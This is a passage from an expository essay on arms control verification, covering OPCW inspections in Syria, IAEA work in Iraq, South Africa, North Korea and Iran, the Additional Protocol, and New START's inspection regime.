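The risk of an inconclusive result seems the most convincing explanation for why no challenge inspection has taken place, because it applies even when the accuser has good intelligence and does not fear retaliation. It is much harder to tell whether the unused right to request one has deterred anyone, since governments have little reason to expect an inspection after almost 30 years without one.

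### Fewer inspections, and what turned up in Syria

Routine inspections remain the OPCW's regular check on industry, but their number appears to have fallen. In March 2026 the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supported "restoring 241 industry inspections", which implies that fewer were taking place. Even 241 visits a year would be few for an industry with thousands of declared plants.

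The larger weakness is that routine inspections cover only sites that a government has declared. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and the threat of American air strikes, and declared a stockpile for destruction. The OPCW later identified 26 problems with that declaration, some involving large quantities of chemical agents and munitions. President Bashar al-Assad's government had not explained most of them when it fell in December 2024.

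Syria's new government gave the inspectors wider access. Between March 2025 and early January 2026 they visited 19 locations, only four of which Syria had declared, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026). The OPCW thinks more than 100 places may have been involved in the weapons programme. It has also collected tens of thousands of pages of documents and interviewed people who worked in the programme. The access also helped settle old allegations. In January 2026 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a pressurised cylinder near the town of Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

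Even when a government cooperated, evidence could be lost if an inspection was delayed. In August 2025 former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The area was unsafe, so the OPCW and Syria postponed the visit, and the OPCW advised Syria not to move the cylinders. When the inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were, then said someone had removed them on 24 December and a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard, inspectors saw parts that might have come from gas cylinders. Syria opened an investigation. The removal may have been a mistake, but the inspectors could no longer establish what the cylinders had contained.

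On 15 June 2026 Syria added facilities, materials, munitions and storage sites to its original declaration, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights. Two weeks later, 19 of the 26 problems with the declaration were still unresolved. The OPCW had said for years that the declaration was incomplete, but Syria made these corrections only after its government changed.

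## Iraq and South Africa, where inspectors had almost unlimited access

Syria's new government let inspectors into sites that Assad had left off Syria's declaration. In the 1990s, Iraq and South Africa gave inspectors at least as much access, though neither did so under a treaty negotiated between equals. Iraq had to admit inspectors after losing the Gulf War of 1991. South Africa invited them in 1993, after secretly building six nuclear bombs and taking them apart.

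The nuclear inspectors in both countries came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards, which are checks that civilian nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. Before 1991, inspectors mostly measured the material a state had declared, at the places it had declared.

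### Resolution 687

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991), which passed on 3 April by 12 votes to 1, made a formal ceasefire depend on Iraq accepting its terms. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres, and everything it could use to make nuclear weapons. It had 15 days to declare what it held and where.

A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes, and the IAEA inspected the nuclear programme. According to the IAEA, its Director General, Hans Blix, set up an Action Team for this on 15 April.

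Inspectors could visit the sites Iraq declared and any others that UNSCOM designated. Their visits had no annual quota, and Iraq had no right to close off sensitive areas. The inspectors could also remove or destroy what they found, whereas inspectors under START could only count weapons and report. In October 1991, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 715* confirmed that UNSCOM could keep designating new sites and flying over the country.

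Iraq could not be sure that cooperating would end the ban on its exports. The ban would end only when the Security Council agreed that Iraq had completed every disarmament step, so the United States could keep it in place by withholding its agreement.

### The programme beside the inspected reactor

Iraq's first nuclear declaration was so incomplete that the IAEA asked for another. The second covered the civilian programme fairly accurately but left out the main sites of a secret weapons programme. The secret programme's experimental work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the research centre IAEA inspectors had been visiting for years. A map in Physics Today (1992) also shows Tarmiya and its duplicate at Ash Sharqat, built to enrich uranium on an industrial scale, and Al Atheer, where Iraq worked on the bomb's design.

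Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, a physicist and senior official in the programme, repeatedly told the inspectors that Iraq had followed all the safeguards rules for its reactor. Even if he was right, checks on the reactor could not reveal enrichment in other buildings.

Natural uranium is only 0.711 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment raises this share, to about 80 or 90 per cent for a simple bomb. Iraq's main enrichment method used magnets to bend a beam of uranium ions. The lighter uranium-235 ions follow a slightly tighter curve and land in a separate collector. In Iraq's larger machines the beam had a radius of 120 centimetres, and the two kinds of ion would land only about 1.5 centimetres apart after half a turn. The United States had used the method during the Second World War, but it consumed so much electricity that few people expected anyone to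 revive it.

The first inspectors at Tarmiya took it for a chemical plant. Demetrius Perricos, one of the IAEA's leading inspectors, recalled in a discussion recorded by PNNL, an American government laboratory, that a veteran of the wartime bomb project then studied their photographs in the Action Team's offices. Besides access, the inspectors needed someone who knew what the buildings were for.

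Iraq had meanwhile dismantled the machines and was moving the parts around the country. In late June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries carrying the parts away from a base near Fallujah while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. After being caught, Iraq laid the parts out in a field for inspection. In September Iraqi forces kept another team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors refused to give up documents about the weapons programme.

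The IAEA's 1991 report on the eighth nuclear inspection describes "persistent efforts" that November to conceal who had supplied the equipment, although the team identified some manufacturers. According to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, Iraq's programme had been expected to produce large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s.

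Even with four years of access to almost any building in Iraq, inspectors missed things. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq promptly invited the IAEA to Baghdad and blamed him for withholding information. In the talks that followed, the IAEA learned more about Iraq's crash programme, begun after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, to make a bomb from the enriched uranium in its safeguarded reactor fuel.

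### Why Iraq kept obstructing

Iraq went on blocking inspectors after it had little left to hide. In June 1996 the UN Security Council, in *Resolution 1060*, called Iraq's exclusion of an inspection team from designated sites a clear violation. In February 1998 the UN and Iraq agreed on special procedures for inspecting eight presidential sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*. But the inspectors left that December, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq.

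Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that by then Saddam mainly feared for his own safety. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had placed its people on inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had good reason to enter them, but a visit would also show how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office, responsible for concealing the weapons programmes, also protected Saddam. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved such places, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss whether the latest request would endanger the regime.

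This explains Iraq's behaviour in the late 1990s better than its behaviour in 1991, when the lorries at Fallujah were carrying parts of a nuclear weapons programme. Those early deceptions made the later fear hard to recognise. Senior American officials took each refusal as a sign of hidden weapons, though some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might be protecting himself. In 2003 the United States invaded, and its search teams found that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. They also concluded that Saddam planned to resume them once sanctions ended, so even after a full inspection in 1998, inspectors would have had to keep checking for years.

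### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa began secret research on nuclear explosives in 1971, officially for mining, and in 1974 its prime minister approved a small arsenal. The government feared Soviet influence in southern Africa and the Cuban troops in Angola. It completed its first device in 1979. By November 1989, when it decided to stop, it had six devices and the uranium core for a seventh. On 26 February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered the bombs dismantled.

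South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991. State engineers melted down the uranium from its bombs and returned the last of it to the Atomic Energy Corporation on 6 September, and the country's safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September. The IAEA therefore never saw a complete bomb. South Africa declared its nuclear material but did not say what it had been used for. ISIS's *South Africa's Secret Nuclear Weapons* (1994) points out that the treaty did not require it to, though the weapon-grade metal among the declared material made inspectors suspicious.

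The year of visits before South Africa's disclosure shows how little access can reveal when the host does not explain what the inspectors are seeing. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the authorities admitted inspectors everywhere they asked to go. On a tip, the team visited Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari desert, and found a metal building with a large concrete ramp inside. Their hosts said the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. The team reported no evidence of nuclear testing. South Africa had never tested a bomb there, but it had dug two shafts at Vastrap for that purpose.

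De Klerk disclosed the programme to parliament on 24 March 1993 and invited the IAEA to examine it. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes a standing invitation to any site connected with the old programme, with requests to visit other places handled case by case. This is a little narrower than the access to any place at any time that people often describe. Inspectors went back to Vastrap and in July watched workers fill the shafts with sand and reinforced concrete.

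### Reconstructing fifteen years of uranium production

Inspectors could measure the highly enriched uranium that South Africa handed over, but it was harder to tell whether the country had made more and kept some back. The uranium had all come from one pilot plant, which ran from 1974 to 1990 with some long interruptions.

An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into a small amount of enriched product and a much larger amount of waste, called tails. All the uranium-235 that goes in has to end up in either the product or the tails. South African officials estimated that their tails held an average of 4.56 grams of uranium-235 per kilogram, compared with 7.11 grams in natural uranium, so about 2.55 grams had gone into the product for every kilogram of tails. *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1994) gives South Africa's unpublished figure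 for the tails as 370,643 kilograms. Multiplying that by 2.55 grams gives about 945 kilograms of uranium-235 in the product.

The South Africans put the standard deviation of the 4.56 figure at 0.71 grams. The table shows what happens if the true average was two standard deviations lower or higher, assuming, as Cochran did, that a bomb needs 54 kilograms of uranium-235.

| Uranium-235 per kilogram of tails | Uranium-235 in the product | Enough for about |
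|---|---|---|
| 3.14 grams | 1,471 kilograms | 27 bombs |
| 4.56 grams | 945 kilograms | 17 bombs |
| 5.98 grams | 419 kilograms | 8 bombs |

The simplified balance overstates how much was available for weapons, because the plant also made reactor fuel and produced tails during start-up before it had any product. Cochran allowed for this and estimated 758 kilograms, but the uncertainty was still 526 kilograms, nearly ten bombs' worth.

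The uranium-235 content of the tails was so uncertain because the plant's managers thought this waste almost worthless. They measured the enriched uranium carefully but had no formal programme for measuring the tails, which were stored in about 600 cylinders. The cylinders were filled in layers, and the uranium-235 content of the tails had varied between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent over the years, so a sample from one layer could easily misrepresent the whole cylinder.

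South Africa said that the gap between the calculated amount and the uranium it had was less than a fifth of the 526 kilograms. The gap could still be about 100 kilograms, enough for two bombs. It would disappear if the tails had held 4.83 grams per kilogram instead of 4.56, a difference well within the uncertainty. Cochran warned that better measurements might just as easily widen the gap.

The IAEA tried to use records to narrow the uncertainty about how much highly enriched uranium South Africa had made. States had to keep such records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. Inspectors compared registers of uranium entering and leaving the enrichment plant with logs of when each part of the plant was running, and with its electricity use from 1980 onwards. Secret production would have needed extra uranium and running time, so hiding it in the records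 would have required altering thousands of entries consistently. The inspectors also studied chemical losses peculiar to the plant's process and calculated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made.

By September 1993, after 22 missions, the apparent discrepancy had shrunk substantially. The IAEA thought it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced. That cautious conclusion seems justified, but much of the evidence came from records South Africa supplied. Outsiders could not repeat the calculation because the government kept the size of its stockpile secret.

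### What the destroyed documents cost

On 17 March 1993, de Klerk ordered the destruction of the weapons programme's technical documents. His officials finished on 23 March, the day before he told parliament about the programme. The surviving dismantling records were brief handwritten lists, and there were none for the parts of the first device. Inspectors had to match serial numbers on the remaining components against logbooks that recorded how workers had built each weapon.

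Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the experimental devices either, but that mattered less because neither can fuel a bomb of this type. Records of the highly enriched uranium passing between the Atomic Energy Corporation and Armscor, the state arms company that built most of the bombs, had survived, and an audit of them showed that all of it had come back. Without those records, the inspectors could have confirmed that six bombs no longer existed but would have struggled to show that there had been only six.

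Destroying the designs was still defensible, since anyone who obtained them could have used them. The IAEA recommended destroying the remaining parts and drawings that revealed the design, and keeping the archive for only three more months in case questions arose. A government could avoid some of this loss by inviting inspectors before it begins dismantling, but it would then have to show them intact bombs.

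The African National Congress, which was about to win power, wanted to know what had happened to "every gram" of the weapons-grade uranium, according to Green Left's *ANC demands full truth on nuclear weapons*. The government withheld the names of foreign companies or states that had sold it uranium. The IAEA did not include South Africa among the countries where it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear material until its statement for 2010, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*.

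### Who can afford to be this open

Giving up a weapon removes most of the risk of admitting inspectors. South Africa could show them the vaults where it had stored its bombs because the vaults were empty. An American missile base under START still held weapons that the country relied on, so the trade-off between transparency and security was much sharper there. South Africa also stood to gain from openness, because some governments still suspected it after the clean report of 1992, and only an account of the whole programme was likely to satisfy them.

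By the late 1990s Iraq, like South Africa, had no nuclear weapons, and it had also given up its chemical and biological weapons. It still could not risk full openness, because the inspectors wanted to see the places and people that protected Saddam Hussein. Disarming makes inspection safer for a state only if the inspected sites do not also protect something it needs. In South Africa, by contrast, de Klerk was already negotiating an end to white minority rule, and no foreign power was using inspections to try to overthrow him.

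Iraq's terms are a poor model for a treaty, since no undefeated government is likely to accept them. Governments instead used the lesson of Tuwaitha to widen the IAEA's ordinary rights. South Africa is a more attractive model, but its openness was selective. The country also had chemical and biological weapons programmes, and *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons* records that only the nuclear programme underwent international verification.

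The South African method would also be harder to apply to a large arsenal. If a country had produced 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and could account for 99 per cent of it, far better than South Africa's first calculations allowed, the missing 5 tonnes would still be enough for more than 80 bombs of the South African type.

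## The IAEA Additional Protocol and complementary access

After the discoveries at Tuwaitha, the IAEA's members set out to give its inspectors wider rights in states that, unlike defeated Iraq, could refuse to grant them. On 15 May 1997, the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement for this purpose. A state that accepts it must describe much more of its nuclear industry and let inspectors into places where it has declared no nuclear material.

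### Counting material at agreed points

A committee wrote the model for the NPT's safeguards agreements in 1970 and 1971, and the IAEA published it in 1972 as INFCIRC/153. The safeguards were meant to detect in time if a state diverted enough nuclear material from civilian use to make a weapon.

The main method was accounting. Suppose a plant starts the year with 50 kilograms of plutonium, receives 800 and ships out 790. It should have 60 left. If inspectors measure only 57, the other 3 kilograms are "material unaccounted for", and the IAEA has to judge whether measurement errors explain the gap. The IAEA assumes a first bomb needs about 8 kilograms of plutonium. A 1 per cent error in measuring the 800 kilograms received would also be 8 kilograms, so inspectors also use seals and cameras to check that nobody moves material between measurements.

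On routine visits, inspectors could enter only "strategic points" that the IAEA and the state had agreed in advance, such as the place where a plant weighs its incoming material. The IAEA's model text also limited their time there. Each reactor added 50 inspector-days a year to a country's maximum. For a plant handling plutonium, the allowance was 30 times the square root of its stock or yearly output in kilograms, whichever was larger. That gave 900 inspector-days for a plant that shipped 900 kilograms a year, and only 1,800 for one that shipped four times as much.

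West Germany and Japan were among the states that wanted such limits. Both had young nuclear industries that hoped to sell abroad, and their American and British competitors worked in countries the NPT exempted from inspection. Companies feared that inspectors would interrupt production and pass designs to rivals. The model text therefore let the IAEA ask only for the minimum information it needed, required it to protect industrial secrets, and barred it from sending an inspector the state had rejected.

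The system worked well for the material that states declared. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history written for the US government, reports no significant diversion of it. But the IAEA had little chance of finding undeclared material or activities. States did not have to declare a workshop that made centrifuge parts, because it contained no nuclear material. They also did not have to report a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so Iraq could come close to finishing a secret enrichment plant before it had to report it.

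### North Korea's refusal

To get past these limits, the IAEA could request a special inspection under INFCIRC/153 if it thought its information was inadequate. The inspection could cover undeclared places. The state had to agree, but if it refused, the Board could demand access and report the state to the UN Security Council. Governments came to see such a request as an accusation. Before 1993 the IAEA had made only one special inspection, in Romania, at the request of a new government that wanted to clear up what its predecessor had done.

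North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992. The government declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in one operation, from a few dozen damaged fuel elements. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and wiped the insides of the sealed boxes where technicians had handled it. Separation removes americium, which then builds up again as one form of plutonium decays. About 5 per cent of that form has decayed after one year and 14 per cent after three, so the amount of americium shows when the separation happened. The samples pointed to several operations rather than the one North Korea had declared.

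Waste from the process would help to show how much plutonium North Korea had really made. Satellite photographs that the United States gave to the IAEA showed two structures near the plant that looked like disguised waste stores. When the IAEA's staff showed the pictures to the Board, its members were "stunned to silence", according to Rosenthal and colleagues. North Korea said the structures were military and refused to let inspectors in. Early in 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, formally requested a special inspection.

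North Korea rejected Blix's request and then the Board's demand, and threatened to leave the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which called on it to comply but could not force it to. Talks with the United States led to the 1994 Agreed Framework, which froze the plants under IAEA supervision and put off the question of past production.

The IAEA had detected a false declaration using its existing rights, swipe samples and another country's satellite images. It failed at the next step, when its only tool was a request to visit suspect sites that amounted to a public accusation. The right to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention has the same drawback. A routine right to visit such sites, with no accusation implied, would have made it harder for North Korea to treat the request as a provocation, though a government with something to hide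 might still have refused.

### What each side gave up

In April 1993 a group of experts advising Blix recommended stronger safeguards, drawing partly on the managed access rules of the new Chemical Weapons Convention. Later that year the IAEA started a programme called 93+2 to produce detailed proposals within two years. Its staff tested new methods in member states and separated the measures that existing agreements allowed from those that needed new legal authority. In 1995 the Board accepted that inspectors could take environmental samples wherever they already had access. The measures that needed new authority went into a draft protocol, which a committee open to all IAEA members negotiated from July 1996 to April 1997.

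Germany was reluctant. In 1993 its representative had worried that the IAEA would look like an "international police force". Rosenthal and colleagues cite the analyst Oliver Meier, who wrote that Germany stalled until President Bill Clinton telephoned Chancellor Helmut Kohl. German officials also repeated the old complaint that the nuclear powers would escape the burden.

The nuclear powers had hoped that the protocol would apply only to other states. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in the second volume of the history, conclude that the protocol would have failed if the nuclear powers had not changed their minds. At the meeting that approved it, the United States offered to accept the whole protocol except where its national security was involved. Britain and France accepted measures, including some visits, for activities that involved states without nuclear weapons. Russia and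 China offered similar measures without the visits. Inspections in a country that already has nuclear weapons add little to verification, but the offers made it politically easier for Germany and Japan to accept the rules in full.

The IAEA's staff and the United States also dropped a proposal that states report imports as well as exports of nuclear equipment, and the United States dropped one for reports on goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses. The final text does let the IAEA ask an importing state to confirm a particular shipment. Many developing countries feared that stronger safeguards would take money from the technical help they received, and some of them also wanted more notice before visits.

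India, Pakistan and Cuba, which were outside the NPT, spent about three-quarters of their statements arguing that the protocol should not apply to states like them. The committee settled on a text that those states could accept or ignore.

### What a state has to declare

Under the older agreement, a state declared its nuclear material and the plants that contained it. The protocol adds the activities that would support a secret programme:

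- research related to making or processing nuclear fuel, even where it uses no nuclear material
- every building on the site of a nuclear plant, with its use and contents
- uranium mines, and the plants that concentrate the ore
- factories that make specialised equipment, such as centrifuge rotors
- exports of nuclear equipment

States must also declare their approved plans for developing their nuclear industry over the next ten years (Congressional Research Service, 2017). They must update most entries by 15 May each year.

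The IAEA can compare each of these entries with the others. A country that makes centrifuge rotors but declares no enrichment research would need to explain the discrepancy. Export reports are especially useful because one government supplies information about another, so a state that lies about its purchases also needs its supplier to lie.

### Where inspectors may go

Visits under the protocol are called complementary access. The IAEA must not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", a limit that reassured governments that feared a second round of routine inspections. Inspectors' rights depend on the type of location.

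| Place | Reason for a visit | What inspectors may do |
|---|---|---|
| Any building on the site of a nuclear plant | To make sure that nothing undeclared is there | Look around, take swabs, use radiation detectors, apply seals |
| Uranium mines and stores of low-grade or exempted material | To make sure that nothing undeclared is there | Look around, take swabs, use radiation detectors, count and sample the material, check records |
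| Closed-down plants | To confirm that they are closed | The same as on the site of a working plant |
| Declared research laboratories and equipment factories | To settle a question or inconsistency | Look around, take swabs, use radiation detectors, check production and shipping records |
| Any other place in the country | To settle a question or inconsistency | Take swabs, then look around and use radiation detectors if the swabs leave the question open |

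The access in the first row would have closed the gap that Iraq exploited at Tuwaitha, because inspectors need no suspicion to enter a building next to a declared one. The access in the last row comes closest to the "anywhere, anytime" inspections that Washington abandoned in 1987, but it is weaker. If a state cannot provide access, for example because a private owner objects, it has to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA at nearby locations or by other means.

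For most visits, the IAEA must give at least 24 hours' written notice, with reasons. Egypt and Syria had asked for 48 hours. For inspectors already on the site for another inspection, the IAEA's staff had proposed no notice at all, while Belgium, Germany and Japan wanted 24 hours. Trials during 93+2 helped settle the matter, as inspectors who asked to see another building on the site were let in within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases. The final rule for such requests is two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances, and the IAEA alone decides what is exceptional.

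A day's notice is rarely long enough to remove every trace of uranium. Work with uranium scatters particles too small to see, which settle on walls, floors and equipment. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories measure the uranium-235 in single particles. A particle with 20 per cent uranium-235, far above the natural level, must have come from an enrichment plant, but not necessarily one in that country, because imported second-hand equipment can carry particles with it. Inspectors therefore often need records and interviews to establish where the particles came from.

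The protocol also allows managed access, which a state can use to protect commercial secrets, to meet safety or security rules, or to prevent the spread of information that would help others make weapons. Germany insisted on the last of these grounds because of its centrifuge designs. Several governments wanted to add national security or classified information as grounds, but the Netherlands objected that a state could then label whatever it liked as classified. The final list leaves both out, and managed access must not stop inspectors from doing what is needed to check for undeclared work.

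### From a shipping report to a conclusion

In a hypothetical example of how these rules fit together, a supplier reports exporting 3 tonnes of heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons. The importing state has declared no reactor of that kind. When the IAEA asks about the shipment, the state confirms it and names a university laboratory as the user, but the laboratory's declared research does not involve heavy water.

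The IAEA must normally give the state a chance to explain before requesting a visit. The state says the laboratory is testing pumps. The IAEA isn't satisfied and gives 24 hours' notice of a visit. At the laboratory, the inspectors find a test rig, count the drums and check the count against the shipping records. The university covers a private company's machine in the next bay but lets the inspectors swab the floor around it.

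The IAEA must tell the state what its inspectors did within 60 days. If the drums add up to 3 tonnes and the swabs show no uranium or plutonium, it tells the state the result within 30 days of reaching it, and the matter is closed. If a swab contains plutonium, the IAEA asks where it came from, and the case can go to the Board if the answer is not credible. The IAEA does not have to accuse the state of anything to gain access in either case.

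### The broader conclusion

Under INFCIRC/153 alone, the IAEA can conclude only that a state's declared nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. With an Additional Protocol also in force, it can eventually reach what it calls the broader conclusion, that all the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. It bases this conclusion on the state's declarations, inspection results, visits, satellite images and published information about the country.

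In the 1996 talks, Germany objected that nobody can establish the absence of something. The IAEA's staff replied that they claimed to do so only for a particular location, not a whole country. The broader conclusion does cover a whole country, and the IAEA avoids the objection by reporting that it found "no indication" of undeclared material or activities. The value of that finding depends on how thoroughly the IAEA has looked, which outsiders cannot easily check because most of the evidence is confidential.

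A state that receives the broader conclusion can have its spent reactor fuel inspected less often. Before 1997 the IAEA checked this fuel every three months, since a state that removed some could extract plutonium from it in a few months. Extraction requires a separation plant, so if the IAEA is confident that the state has no secret one, it can check the fuel once a year instead. The experts who advised Blix had suggested this trade in 1993, and the IAEA calls the resulting approach integrated safeguards. If the broader conclusion is wrong, the IAEA has missed secret nuclear activity and is also checking the declared fuel less often.

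By the end of 2024, 182 states had safeguards agreements covering all their nuclear material, and 137 of them also had an Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA reached the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137, including Morocco for the first time. A table by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, shows that 71 of the 75 were under integrated safeguards. In 2024 the IAEA made more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities (IAEA (2025)). Complementary access is a small part of its field work, probably fewer than 200 visits a year.

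### The states without a protocol

Most of the 45 states that had a full safeguards agreement but no protocol in force at the end of 2024 have little or no nuclear material. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt are exceptions. They can legally decline a protocol because the NPT requires a safeguards agreement but does not mention a protocol, and the 1996–97 committee never debated making it compulsory.

Egypt objects mainly to the position of Israel, which has never joined the NPT and does not accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. In 1996 Egypt wanted the protocol to include a commitment to "universal and non-discriminatory" application, and it has refused to accept more obligations while its neighbour has so few. Brazil argues that states without nuclear weapons have already done their part while the nuclear powers have not disarmed. It also guards its centrifuge designs, and in 2004 it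 hid the machines behind panels when inspectors came to its enrichment plant at Resende.

Secrecy is the weaker argument, since managed access lets a state protect both commercial designs and information that could help others make weapons. The complaint about fairness is harder to answer, because the nuclear powers chose which parts of the protocol to accept, and better inspections in Brazil would not change that.

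### Iran, from complementary access to closed doors

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the rules voluntarily until 2006, and again from January 2016 under its nuclear deal with the United States and five other powers. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors used complementary access to visit three undeclared sites, Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan. Iran delayed two of the visits for months and allowed them only after the Board passed a resolution in June 2020. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said in a 2025 statement to the Board that swabs from all three sites contained man-made uranium particles. The particles at Varamin had survived for about 16 years after Iran demolished most of the buildings.

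By then the deal was failing. The United States had left it in 2018 and restored its sanctions. In December 2020, after the assassination of a leading Iranian nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament ordered the government to stop applying the protocol unless Iran got sanctions relief. The government stopped on 23 February 2021. Inspectors could still measure uranium at Iran's declared plants, and they recorded its enrichment to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. They could no longer visit the workshops that made centrifuge parts, so they lost track of how many machines Iran had. To see another place like Varamin, they would have needed a special inspection.

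Questions about the particles remained, and in November 2024 the Board asked for a full assessment. The resulting IAEA report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), concluded that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material in a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. On 12 June 2025 the Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June.

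Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA altogether. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement on resuming inspections. According to Grossi's statement to the Board (IAEA (2025)), inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities by 19 November, but not to the bombed ones. They had also not seen Iran's enriched uranium, which before the attacks included about 440 kilograms at 60 per cent, enough for around ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. *U.S. Statement* (2025), delivered at the same meeting, complained that Iran had sent no report on its stocks for more than five months. The Board passed a resolution on 20 November, and Iran responded by declaring the September agreement void.

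In 2025 Iran withheld more basic cooperation than it had withdrawn in 2021. Visits to declared plants and reports on uranium stocks are duties under the 1972 model agreement, which Iran had accepted as a member of the NPT and could not lawfully suspend. Its reluctance was still easy to understand, because the IAEA reports to a Board that includes the United States, which could have used an honest account of where the uranium was to choose targets.

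## The loss of inspections, from New START to its expiry in 2026

Russia, like Iran, shut out inspectors it had a legal duty to admit. In August 2022 it stopped American inspectors from visiting its nuclear bases under New START, the successor to START. They never returned, and the limits they had checked also ended when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

### What the 2010 treaty kept and dropped

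Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. Inspections had stopped when START expired, 14 months before New START took effect. In June 2010 General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, warned Congress that without a new treaty the United States would have "no insight into what they're doing" (Liang and Kimball, 2026, *New START on the Brink*).

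The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Launchers and bombers, deployed or not, could total no more than 800. Both sides met the limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018. The table compares the main monitoring rules with START's.

| | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads counted on a missile | A fixed number for each type | The number actually on each missile |
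| Warheads counted on a bomber | Ten for each of the first 150 American cruise-missile bombers, one for a bomber without such missiles | One |
| Short-notice inspections a year | 28 | 18 |
| Permanent post at a missile factory | Yes | No |
| Sharing of telemetry | Nearly all flight tests | Up to five a year |
| Serial numbers | Missiles for mobile launchers | All missiles and heavy bombers |

Ten of the 18 inspections were Type One, at bases with deployed weapons. The other eight were Type Two, at places that held only non-deployed weapons. Inspectors could also use Type Two inspections to check that the host had converted or destroyed weapons as it claimed.

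New START's way of counting warheads made inspections more revealing. Suppose a Russian base has 30 missiles of a type that START counted as six warheads each. START would have counted 180 warheads, however many the missiles carried. Under New START, Russia might declare four warheads on 20 of the missiles and six on the other ten, or 140 in all. At the start of a Type One inspection, the escorts state how many warheads each missile carries, and the team then picks one missile to check. If a missile declared with four warheads has five, the declaration is false, whereas START inspectors would have accepted up to six. If Russia had understated the number on six of the 30 missiles, the team would have a one in five chance of picking one of them.

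The bomber rule was much cruder. American bombers have not carried nuclear weapons in peacetime since 1992, so an actual count would have been zero, and the negotiators agreed to count each aircraft as one warhead. Hundreds of bombs and cruise missiles stored nearby did not count.

The cut from 28 inspections a year under START to 18 under New START was mostly a simplification. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that a Type One visit combined START's data update and reentry vehicle inspections. There were also only 35 Russian sites to inspect, compared with 70 in four countries under START. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes Admiral Mike Mullen, then the highest-ranking American officer, as saying there would be "almost twice as many inspections per facility" each year. This is true only if each Type One visit counts as two. Actual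 visits per site rose from 0.4 a year to about 0.5, and deterring cheating depends on how often inspectors visit as well as how much they do on each visit.

Losing the post at the Votkinsk missile factory weakened verification. Russia instead told the United States in advance when a new missile would leave, and inspectors might later find its serial number at a base. If Russia had sent out a missile without reporting it, no inspector would have been at the gate to notice. Moscow gave up little in return, since the United States made no mobile missiles for Russians to count.

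Woolf suggested in 2011 that both governments might need less monitoring because, after the Cold War, each was more confident that the other meant to comply. Each side still used almost all the visits it was allowed. The State Department counted 328 inspections and more than 25,000 notifications between the two sides. Their full quotas for nine years would have totaled 324 inspections, and the visits stopped soon after the ninth year ended.

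### From a pause to a suspension

In March 2020 the two governments agreed to halt inspections because of the pandemic. They also stopped meetings of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which handled compliance questions, but kept exchanging data and notifications. In February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired, Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it for five years, the only extension it allowed.

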